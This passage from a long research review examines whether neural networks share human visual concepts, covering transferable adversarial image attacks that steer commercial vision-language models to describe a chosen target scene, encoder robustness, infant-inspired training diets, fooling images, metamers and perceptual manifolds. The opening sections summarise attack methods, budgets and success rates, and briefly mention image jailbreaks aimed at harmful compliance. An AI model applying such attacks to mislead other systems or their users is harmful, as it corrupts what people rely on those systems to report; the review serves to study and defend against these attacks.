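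Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, paired 1,000 photographs with unrelated target photographs. They altered each photograph until three open CLIP models represented it more like its target, then showed the altered photographs to ten commercial models that had not been used to make them. On average, 77.1% of the models' descriptions matched the target scene, with rates ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 77.2%. For example, models described an altered photograph of a butterfly as a person in bed with cats.

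"Matched" is a fairly loose standard. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of the altered picture and the target were, and any score above 0.5 out of 1 counted. A score just above 0.5 meant the same subject with some details missing. Under the strictest thresholds, success fell close to zero for many models, so the attack usually changes the subject but seldom reproduces the whole scene. In a separate test that didn't use this threshold, the attack reduced six of the models' accuracy on questions about the original photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

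The perturbation budget was 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, which is not invisible. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested whether people could tell altered photographs of faces from the originals. That attack was aimed at image generators, so the last column is only a rough guide:

| Budget | Success on six commercial models (Nie and colleagues) | People's accuracy with original and altered faces paired |
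|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | | No better than chance |
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 60.8% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% | |
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 88.3% |

At 16/255, then, people can usually notice the change if they compare the two pictures, but that doesn't mean they see the target. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, people made few errors about what a single picture showed, even with changes of this size. Changes too small to see may not transfer at all. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) tried to make models incoherent instead of steering them to a chosen scene, and its perturbations of 1% of the brightness range failed to transfer. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that the smallest perturbations mostly exploit flaws in one set of weights.

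Newer models do not appear to be more resistant. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested their attack and an earlier one on models released after those in Nie and colleagues' main test, which included the same two attacks:

| Model | Tested by | Earlier attack | Zhao and colleagues' attack | Nie and colleagues' attack |
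|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Nie and colleagues | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 60% | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 61% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nie and colleagues | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 85% | 97% | |

The two teams may have used different pictures and scoring, so the table does not prove that newer models are more vulnerable. But it does not support the prediction that such patterns lose their effect as models improve. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with success rates of up to 93% for pictures made without querying the target model.

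More reasoning does not reliably help models avoid the mistake either. On GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded slightly more often when the model reasoned at high effort before answering (70%) than when it answered directly (64%).

Some models are much harder to steer toward a chosen description. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models, using full access to each model's image encoder. With changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, they got the description they wanted 47.1% of the time from Granite-Vision, 27.7% from FastVLM, 20.9% from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.6% from Phi-3.5-Vision. But when any wrong description counted as success, the attack succeeded against Phi-3.5-Vision 95.7% of the time, so that model was not robust in general. Its low targeted figure may also be partly due to a weak attack,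 which did worse on all four models than Nie and colleagues' attack did on commercial models, despite larger changes and direct access.

### What the models share

Models from ten companies respond strongly to patterns that barely affect people, which suggests that the models share features people lack. In terms of the natural abstraction hypothesis, this would be evidence for *convergence* between learning systems and against *human-compatibility*. However, the models do not provide independent evidence, because their makers train them on much the same web data and some may use image encoders that resemble CLIP.

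What the models share also seems partly meaningful. Nie and colleagues' attack used captions of the target scene as well as the target photograph. Without the captions, its average success on six models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. A caption contains no pixels of the target, so it can help only through the meaning CLIP encodes from it. They also found that CLIP's late layers represent pictures and captions in similar ways, and that its late visual layers resemble those of two open vision-language models. They attribute the attack's transfer to this shared space of high-level meaning, although the EPFL team's doubts about similarity scores apply here too.

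When Nie and colleagues amplified three of the perturbations, the outlines of target objects became visible. Some resemblance is expected because the attack was designed to imitate the target photograph, and three examples are too few to show how typical it is.

Given an altered photograph of an ostrich, the models described people riding an elephant, so the attack had transferred a relation between objects as well as the objects. Other descriptions blended the two scenes. When the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, several models put the sheep inside a red vehicle, and some mentioned the name "Yamaha" on its side. A few called the picture surreal or digitally edited. An arbitrary glitch would be unlikely to produce such orderly mixtures. The altered picture works more like a double exposure in which the fainter photograph dominates. People are also slightly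 sensitive to such faint content, as Veerabadran and colleagues showed, but they give it far less weight.

### Why attacks on the input transfer

Transfer shows that models respond alike to pictures, which is less than showing that they work alike inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, illustrate the difference with a short proof. Suppose a network turns a picture x into a list of internal values φ(x) and computes its output as

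f(x) = w·φ(x),

where w is a list of weights. Now build a second network with internal values Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every picture, and any change to the picture affects them equally.

If an attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the internal values, the first network's output moves by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the second output is as likely to move away from the attacker's goal as toward it. For the δ that works best on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first, where H is the number of internal values. With 1,000 values, that is 2.5%.

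Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pictures transferred well, while changes to the internal values mostly did not, apart from some in the first layer. This failure to transfer is not evidence that the classifiers had different concepts. The two networks in the proof differ by a rotation, which preserves all distances, so they group pictures identically. They would pass a test of internal similarity structure even though internal attacks do not transfer between them.

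Their explanation at first seems to conflict with the results on commercial models. Two earlier studies had failed to make images that would each get multiple vision-language models to comply with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in models that attach an image encoder to a language model, an image reaches the language model much like a change to its internal values. Each system has its own connecting layer, which translates images into a different internal code. They found that these codes differed between every pair of models they could compare.

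The most likely reason Nie and colleagues' pictures transferred so well is that the attackers wanted models to report something a picture can show, such as a person in bed with cats. Every competent model has to map pictures of that scene to similar descriptions, whatever code it uses. A picture can't depict compliance with a harmful request, so an attack with that goal has to exploit the code of a particular system. On this account, attacks transfer when they change what the picture appears to show. Nobody has tested this by giving the same attack both kinds of goal, but it fits the other signs that what the models share is partly meaningful.

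Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared ten image encoders on one photograph and found that the encoders focused on noticeably different regions.

### The image encoder or the concept

A driver who sees a mirage on a hot road may believe there is water ahead, slow down and expect the tyres to get wet. Nobody would conclude that the driver has an alien concept of water, because every inference is correct given what the road looks like. A vision-language model may be making a similar mistake if its encoder represents a photograph of something else as a street market. When the model then mentions stalls and shoppers, it reasons correctly about markets from a false input. This would also explain why longer reasoning doesn't help, since it builds on the same input.

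The comparison has limits, because the driver can go closer and look again, and may know about mirages, while the model usually has only the one picture. People can also know that something is an illusion and still see it, and the models that called a picture surreal but still described sheep came close to this. The comparison also doesn't show that every part of a model's concept is humanlike. A vision-language model might draw humanlike inferences about markets but recognize them in a way no person would.

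Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, came closest to isolating which part of the system is at fault. They replaced only the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model. The replacement was a version of CLIP trained to represent an altered picture almost as the original CLIP represented the unaltered one. They then altered pictures to try to make LLaVA output one of six fixed sentences, using 25 pictures for each sentence. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded, even with changes of only 2/255, which people cannot see. With the new encoder, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255.

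The language model was the same in both cases, so the attack depended on the fragile encoder. The new encoder was still vulnerable to disruption. On a measure of similarity to captions written by people, its captions scored 102.4 for ordinary photographs and 40.9 when an attacker tried only to spoil them with changes of 4/255. With the original encoder, the scores were 115.5 and 3.1.

Schlarmann and colleagues also made the opposite comparison, using OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which have the same CLIP encoder but different language models. Images made to mislead OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, but hardly affected LLaVA when it had a robust encoder.

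Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA-style models on adversarial pictures. This training made models with a standard CLIP encoder worse on both ordinary and attacked pictures, but it helped models with a robust encoder. This suggests that a language model cannot easily recover what a fragile encoder has lost or distorted.

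Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue instead that the language model largely determines whether an attack succeeds. They altered 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe a coconut, which it did for 38 of them. They tracked how highly the model ranked "coconut" among its 152,064 possible tokens (words or parts of words). Where the encoder's output entered the language model, the attack had raised "coconut" by an average of 5,724 places for those 38 pictures, and by 3,619 for a sample of the pictures on which the attack failed. By the last layer, "coconut" was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the 38, but 1,580 places lower than normal for the failed attacks, apparently because the language model had suppressed the false signal.

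This is weaker evidence than Schlarmann and colleagues' swap, because it comes from observing one model and one target phrase without changing any part of the system. Arokiaraj and colleagues also classed pictures as resistant when an attack on the encoder had worked poorly, so the encoder may have treated the two groups differently in ways that the ranking did not capture. In another of their measurements, "coconut" had a rank of exactly 3,488 for all 200 pictures, altered or not. They regard this as a fixed property of the model, but a measurement error seems at least as likely.

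Their proposal is more plausible for ordinary mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied wrong answers that three open vision-language models gave about unaltered pictures. In 68% to 91% of these errors, the correct answer could be read from the models' middle layers, so the encoder had apparently passed on the necessary information. Yet replacing the activity in those layers almost never changed the final answer, which means the models were not using that information.

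A decisive test for adversarial images would combine such a replacement with questions that go beyond description. Researchers would give the language model the encoder's output for an altered picture, for the original, and for a real photograph of the target scene, such as a market. They would then ask what people there might be buying or what would happen if it rained. If the model's answers about the altered picture matched its answers about the real market, and became correct once it received the original's output, the error would come from the encoder. Arokiaraj and colleagues wanted to replace activity this way, but their software did not allow it. Only the companies behind commercial models could run the test on them, because outsiders cannot inspect or change the models' internal activity.

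## Brain-inspired architectures and developmental training

Schlarmann and colleagues stopped adversarial pictures from controlling a vision-language model by replacing its image encoder with one trained differently, so the encoders in these models don't have to be that fragile. The other gaps between networks and people might also come from how engineers build networks and which pictures they train them on. To test this, some researchers have copied parts of the brain's visual system, and others have copied the way human sight develops.

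### How children see

Children prefer shape from an early age. Lu and colleagues cite figures showing that children aged four to six had an average shape bias of 88% on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, compared with about 96% for adults. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a test in which toddlers recognized familiar objects about as well from silhouettes as from realistic pictures. They did worse with blurred pictures and with isolated patches of detail.

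Newborns' vision is blurred, faint and nearly colourless. However, Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants* reports that recordings from cameras on infants' heads are full of simple, high-contrast patterns, such as lights and the corners of ceilings. The recordings show what infants look at, but not whether this leads them to prefer shape.

Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognizing how parts are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts, which suggests that early vision has lasting effects. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the children missed part of the slow normal development of vision. But a dense cataract blocks nearly all visual patterns, so the cause could be the lack of any useful input rather than the lack of a blurred stage. With networks, researchers can vary only the blur.

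### Building in parts of the visual system

The first stage of VOneNet is a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The model uses Gabor filters, which each respond to edges or stripes of a certain width and tilt at one place in the picture. VOneNet's designers set the filters to fit data from primates, and training changes only the ordinary convolutional network that follows them.

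Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, compared this front end with one modelled on the retina and the relay station between the eye and V1. They tested the networks on small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and bad weather, at five strengths. The table shows how much accuracy rose relative to the same network without a front end:

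| Front end | With ResNet18 | With VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

These are relative gains, so a 10.3% gain would raise an accuracy of 25% to 27.6%. Accuracy on undamaged pictures fell slightly. The gains also depend on the kind of damage. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that a version of VOneNet without the filters for the finest stripes performed better on blurred pictures but worse against adversarial attacks.

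VOneNet's reported resistance to adversarial attacks is less certain. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel had to leave seven VOneNets out of a large comparison because of *gradient masking*. Gradient masking hides or distorts how each pixel affects the error, so an attack that relies on this information can fail even when another method could find harmful changes. Hoak and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier tests overestimated VOneNet's robustness, though they did not measure by how much.

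Topographic networks copy a different feature of the brain, where neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, arranged 121 units of one layer in an 11 × 11 grid. They then trained the network to minimize

classification error + λ · (average distance between neighbours' weights),

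where λ sets how strongly neighbours must resemble each other. The resulting networks tolerated noise better, both in the pictures and in their own weights, than ordinary networks or networks in which neighbours only had to respond alike. Similar units can compensate for one another, which may explain the benefit. However, these were small networks for handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the noise was random. Noise that an attacker designs could push all the similar units the same way.

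A third approach trains a network to match recordings from a brain. The same survey describes networks trained jointly to classify photographs and predict responses in a macaque's V1. These networks gave more weight to the salient parts of a picture and less to irrelevant noise. But copying individual brain responses may give only limited protection against designed perturbations, since Guo and colleagues found that sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex were slightly more sensitive to them than units in adversarially trained networks.

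### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Lu and colleagues changed the network's training images but not its design. They used studies of human eyesight to estimate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. They turned each developmental curve into a filter for the training images and relaxed the filters as training went on. In one version, each pass through the training images represented two months of life. All the test images were unfiltered.

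For sharpness, they blurred each picture by an amount σ, measured in pixels:

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x),

where w is the picture's width and x is visual acuity as a fraction, so that normal adult vision (20/20) is 1. At 20/600, roughly a newborn's acuity, a picture 224 pixels wide gets a blur of about 9 pixels. At 20/20 the blur is only 0.3 pixels.

The contrast filter first splits a picture into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and measures the strength of each. It then deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

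T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here P is the strength of the strongest pattern, t is age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity, which rises to 1 in adulthood. The constants β and λ set how strict the filter is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. With β = 0.0001, the filter for a simulated newborn removes nearly every pattern weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. It removes none for an adult, because 1 − C is then zero. The colour filter mixes each picture with a grey copy and gradually increases the share of colour.

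The researchers tried different settings on a collection of 280,000 photographs and chose three versions. One favoured accuracy, one favoured shape and one balanced the two. They then trained ResNet-50s with the same settings on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories:

| Training | Shape bias, smaller collection | Shape bias, ecoset | Accuracy, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
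| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Diet favouring accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Balanced diet | 0.82 | 0.83 | 58.7% |
| Diet favouring shape | 0.94 | 0.90 | |

The first diet doubled shape bias and slightly improved accuracy, so recognizing ordinary photographs well does not require a preference for texture. Beyond that point, accuracy fell as shape bias rose. The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels.

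Shape bias was one of the two criteria the researchers used to choose the diets, so these scores partly reflect that choice. The settings did carry over to new photographs and designs without further adjustment, so a lucky choice is an unlikely explanation. But the test still has the faults that Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues identified, such as texture in the background.

As a control, Lu and colleagues used the same filter strengths in random order. From the equivalent of about 20 months onwards, shape bias was markedly lower than with the natural order. Degraded pictures therefore increase shape bias more when they come first. A likely reason is that a network that has already learned to classify by shape makes fewer errors once fine texture appears, so further training pushes it less towards relying on texture.

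Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but when the filters were applied separately, the contrast filter had a larger effect. It alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone, 0.44 for blur with the colour filter, and 0.85 for all three. Blur removes fine detail but leaves faint, coarse patterns, which give little information about an object's outline. The contrast filter removes faint patterns of every size and leaves the strong ones, which tend to mark the overall structure. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.73 is large. Blur may still help in other ways. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports that training convolutional networks on blurred pictures that gradually become sharp makes them more robust to many kinds of image damage.

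The diet also helped networks recognise shapes hidden in scenes, a task not used to choose the settings. The version favouring shape, a small network, identified 36.2% of the hidden shapes, more than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It named the scene instead in only 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for other models. The version favouring accuracy identified only 16.4% of the shapes, even though its shape bias was twice that of the ordinary network.

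The comparison may be unfair to the large models. Lu and colleagues write that they told these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt given in their methods section, they only ask for one of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model could detect the hidden animal and still reasonably answer with a label for the scene.

The balanced diet raised accuracy on adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent from 11% to 39%, but the perturbations were limited to about 0.25/255, roughly a thirtieth of the common 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that even at 1/255, most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited flaws specific to that network's weights. The diet may therefore have reduced such flaws without making the network less dependent on the fragile patterns that many networks share. The network was also two to four times as accurate as an ordinarily trained one on heavily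 damaged pictures. Its performance on blurred pictures roughly followed that of humans, but it had trained on blurred pictures.

### Line drawings, edges and video

A more direct way to teach outlines is to begin with line drawings. Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, converted the training photographs of STL-10, a collection with ten classes, into line drawings and trained networks in different orders:

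| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Starting training with drawings improved accuracy on photographs, and the researchers also report a stronger shape bias. Starting with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. On ImageNet, the gain was only about one percentage point.

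The other column shows that after training on drawings and then photographs, the network recognized fewer than a third of the drawings. Training on photographs first and then drawings almost wiped out its ability to recognize photographs. A person can learn to read line drawings without forgetting what a real cat looks like. The drawings gave the network a better starting point for photographs, but it did not learn a stable way to recognize an object in both forms.

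In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on photographs, using both the correct labels and a second network's scores for the same scenes. The second network had been trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so captures edges more reliably than surfaces. The classifier's shape bias moved towards the human level. Shuffling pieces of a picture also hurt its performance more than an ordinary network's, which suggests that it relied more on shape even when shape did not conflict with other cues. Accuracy on photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, and the researchers claim better resistance only to adversarial perturbations of up to 1/255.

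People also learn from movement, which still photographs lack. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, tested this explanation with videos that disrupted objects' appearance but preserved their motion. People and neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex performed well on these videos, whereas most networks trained to recognize things in video did not. World models, which learn by predicting how a scene will continue, did much better and matched the macaque recordings most closely. But they didn't reproduce the cortex's shift from early responses that depend on appearance to later ones that follow motion regardless of appearance. Training on video is therefore not enough by itself, and the training task seems to matter more.

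In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on continuous videos of objects. The videos went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp as training progressed. The researchers credit the early grey and blurred stages with more robust vision.

### Whether brainlike networks are harder to fool

If human vision is robust because of its general organization, networks that resemble it more should resist adversarial attacks better. Hoak and colleagues tested this with 144 networks and 105 measures, covering similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on harder pictures. At an attack budget of 0.25/255, average similarity to the brain accounted for 9% of the variation in robustness between networks, and average similarity to behaviour for 6%. At 1/255, the figures were 3% and 0%, and neither was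 statistically significant.

Some individual measures predicted robustness better. Among the brain measures, similarity to how V2, the area after V1, responds to natural textures was the best predictor at 1/255. Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures remained a good predictor. Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust networks use shape more and process texture in a more humanlike way.

But among 105 measures, a few will correlate with robustness by chance. The comparison also included adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training raises both robustness and scores on the original shape-bias test, so it could produce the correlation even if shape bias does not make a network more robust.

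Making networks more robust does not reliably make them more humanlike. Among the 17 additional robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, the more robust or larger ones did not agree more closely with people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two late visual areas in macaques and found them no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks. By contrast, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* found that robust networks matched human brain scans more closely, so the result may depend on the species, the recordings or the measure of similarity.

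### The same goal with different pictures

The developmental diet leaves the labels and the network's design unchanged, yet it closed about nine tenths of the gap between an ordinary network's shape bias and an adult's. A strong texture bias is therefore not inherent in artificial networks or in the task of labelling photographs. Different rules can fit the same labels, and the order in which a network receives visual information affects which of them it learns.

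This weakens the argument that networks in general have alien concepts. But as with the networks retrained on scrambled textures, it doesn't show that the ordinary ResNet-50 had a humanlike concept. The network trained on the diet closed most of the gap with people on only one measure. It still missed nearly two thirds of the hidden shapes, and its resistance to attacks of ordinary size remains untested.

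The result is mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that capable systems find the same abstractions unaided. It would count against the hypothesis if networks learned to use shape only when researchers imposed the limits of infant vision, but Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti reached human levels of shape bias without those limits. Learning to generate images of objects may have a similar effect to learning to recognize objects in degraded images, because both make overall structure hard to ignore.

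Even a complete copy of primate vision might not produce every human category. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) describes monkeys that could extend many visual distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, to new pictures but failed with categories defined by human culture. In this respect they behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. The monkeys had primate brains and had grown up seeing a moving world, so some of what separates image classifiers from people probably has little to do with vision.

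## Recognizing a concept and optimizing for it

Most of the tests so far began with a picture of something and changed it. Sharing a concept across all possible cases is a much stricter requirement, because most possible pictures show nothing. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such pictures. Nearly all of them look like television static. People say that such a picture shows nothing, but a classifier usually has no label for that and must choose "cat", "truck" or another object.

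Most possible images will never appear in a photograph, so a network can do well on every photograph and still give strange answers on other images. Those answers matter if a person, or the system itself, searches for the images that produce them.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

It doesn't take long to find pictures that a network scores highly for a class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that changes a picture at random and keeps the result if the network scores it higher for some class than any earlier picture. One version changed pixels independently, which produced static. The other changed a formula that sets each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

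Both versions produced images that a network for handwritten digits classified with a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Its median confidence for static was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% or more for 45 classes. For the regular patterns, its median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

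Such figures sound more impressive than they are, because confidence measures one score against the others. A classifier usually converts its scores s into probabilities by

p(c | x) = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_k), summed over all classes k.

Suppose a pattern scores 12 for "starfish" and 0 for the other 999 classes. The network's confidence in "starfish" is then 99.4%. A real photograph might score 20 for "starfish" but also 17 for "crab", and the confidence would be only 95%. The pattern gets higher confidence with weaker evidence of a starfish because it contains no evidence of anything else.

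Many of the patterns make some sense once a person knows the label. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Removing some of a pattern's repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so extra copies of a part counted as extra evidence. This fits the finding that older networks rely on local parts and make little use of their arrangement. Some patterns, but not all, also fooled networks other than the one used to make them.

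The digit network was retrained with an added class for fooling images. It then recognized the old fooling images, but the algorithm still found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining.

### Different pictures, same activity

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*, meaning physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. An adversarial example relies on a change that a network responds to and people ignore. Metamers made for a network can reveal the opposite fault, where the network ignores changes that make the picture unrecognizable to people.

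To make model metamers, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer of a network (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, 2023). They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. In a network that only passes information forward, every later layer and the final label will match too. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories.

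Metamers made from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognized them. For all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, people's accuracy fell with each later stage and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognize, and neither were those from networks trained on stylized pictures, so a preference for texture does not explain the result. Two speech recognition networks had the same problem, and their metamers sounded like noise.

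Other networks usually could not recognize metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 either. Across all the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers. Much of what a network is insensitive to is therefore specific to that network, like the adversarial bugs that affect only one set of weights. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that metamers were easier to recognize when they matched the activity of several networks at once. Vision transformers were an exception, since groups of robust ones produced metamers that looked natural but were still hard to recognize.

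Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable, though never as recognizable as natural photographs. Robustness itself does not seem to be the cause. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that resisted attacks about equally well. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps, and the other used VOneNet's front end. People found the first network's metamers much easier to recognize.

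Each person may also have blind spots that nobody else shares. Researchers cannot make metamers for a person in this way, because the method needs full access to the system's internal activity. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using people's responses as feedback instead. Feather and colleagues argue that idiosyncratic blind spots are not inevitable in a recognition system, because several changes to the networks reduced them.

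### The set of pictures a network accepts

Fooling images and metamers are individual cases. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to describe every picture that a network confidently labels "cat". They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for cats and define it as

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(cat | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of values in a picture, or 3,072 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. To draw a sample, they started from static, with each value chosen at random between 0 and 1. They then changed the picture step by step to raise the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped when it passed 90%.

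They measured how many directions the samples spread out in with the *participation ratio*:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of D perpendicular directions. If samples vary in three directions with variances 1, 1 and 1, d is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, d is 100/81.5, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

| Model | Values per picture | Dimension of accepted set | Dimension of matching photographs |
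|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small pictures | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | no such photographs |

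Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks classify exponentially more pictures as cats than people do. They think this is why adversarial examples exist. A set that fills almost all of the space of pictures must come close to every picture, including every photograph of a dog.

They illustrate the point with a set shaped like an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random. The average squared distance from a random picture to this set is about

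(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size.

The 1/6 is the variance of the difference between two random values between 0 and 1, counted once for each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid extends in every direction.

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and this was the pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Static also had to change more to enter the sets with fewer dimensions. For most networks the accepted samples still looked like noise, but the most robust ones produced a few recognizable animals. In one network that withstood 71% of attacks, the samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and their sets had 80 to 140 dimensions.

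### Photographs are not all that people accept

The figures 3,060 and 10 are not directly comparable, because the first describes pictures that a network would accept and the second describes photographs that people took. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise added, and the noise can vary independently in every pixel. The full set of pictures that people would call a cat therefore extends in all 3,072 directions too.

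The participation ratio partly escapes this objection, because it gives little weight to directions with little variation. Imagine cat photographs that vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, with a total variance of 180, which is an average spread of about 62 brightness levels per value. Adding noise with a spread of 13 levels, or blending each photograph equally with static, has these effects:

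| Set of pictures | Directions with any variation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized cat photographs | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with faint noise | 3,072 | 10.9 |
| Half photograph, half static | 3,072 | 58 |
| Pure static | 3,072 | 3,072 |

People could probably still recognize many of the cats in the blended pictures, but the participation ratio remains far below 3,060, so tolerance for noise does not close the gap. But it undermines the inference from that gap to "exponentially many" pictures, because both sets now have the same number of dimensions in the strict sense. Finding out how many more pictures the network accepts would require comparing the volumes of the two sets.

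The last row of the table shows another problem. The sampling started from static, which has a participation ratio of 3,072, and in networks that were not robust the pictures hardly moved before reaching 90% confidence. Their high dimension is therefore mostly that of the static. Distance moved and measured dimension are not independent evidence, because moving only a short distance guarantees a high dimension. Robust accuracy is also related, since it measures whether a small change can alter a label.

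For CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes, Salvatore and colleagues defined the set as the pictures whose similarity to the caption is at least 0.6. Ordinary cat photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple caption, and static scores about 0.25. The set meant to represent CLIP's concept of a cat therefore leaves out ordinary photographs of cats and contains pictures that only a deliberate search is likely to find. A search can reach 0.6 just as well when the caption is random letters, which suggests that scores this high have little to do with meaning.

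A narrower claim survives these objections. A very small change to almost any picture of static can make an ordinary network confidently label it "cat", though people still see static. A person would need to see much of a cat before using that label. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs of other things, the changes needed were slightly smaller and varied across networks in the same way.

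### The method of search

Static is not the only thing to be found at high scores. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also adjusted pictures to raise their similarity to a caption in CLIP, but obtained recognizable scenes, such as an erupting volcano and Cambridge on a winter night. They did not train a generator. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they built each picture from layers of every resolution, from a single block of colour to the full 224 × 224 pixels:

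I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ)),

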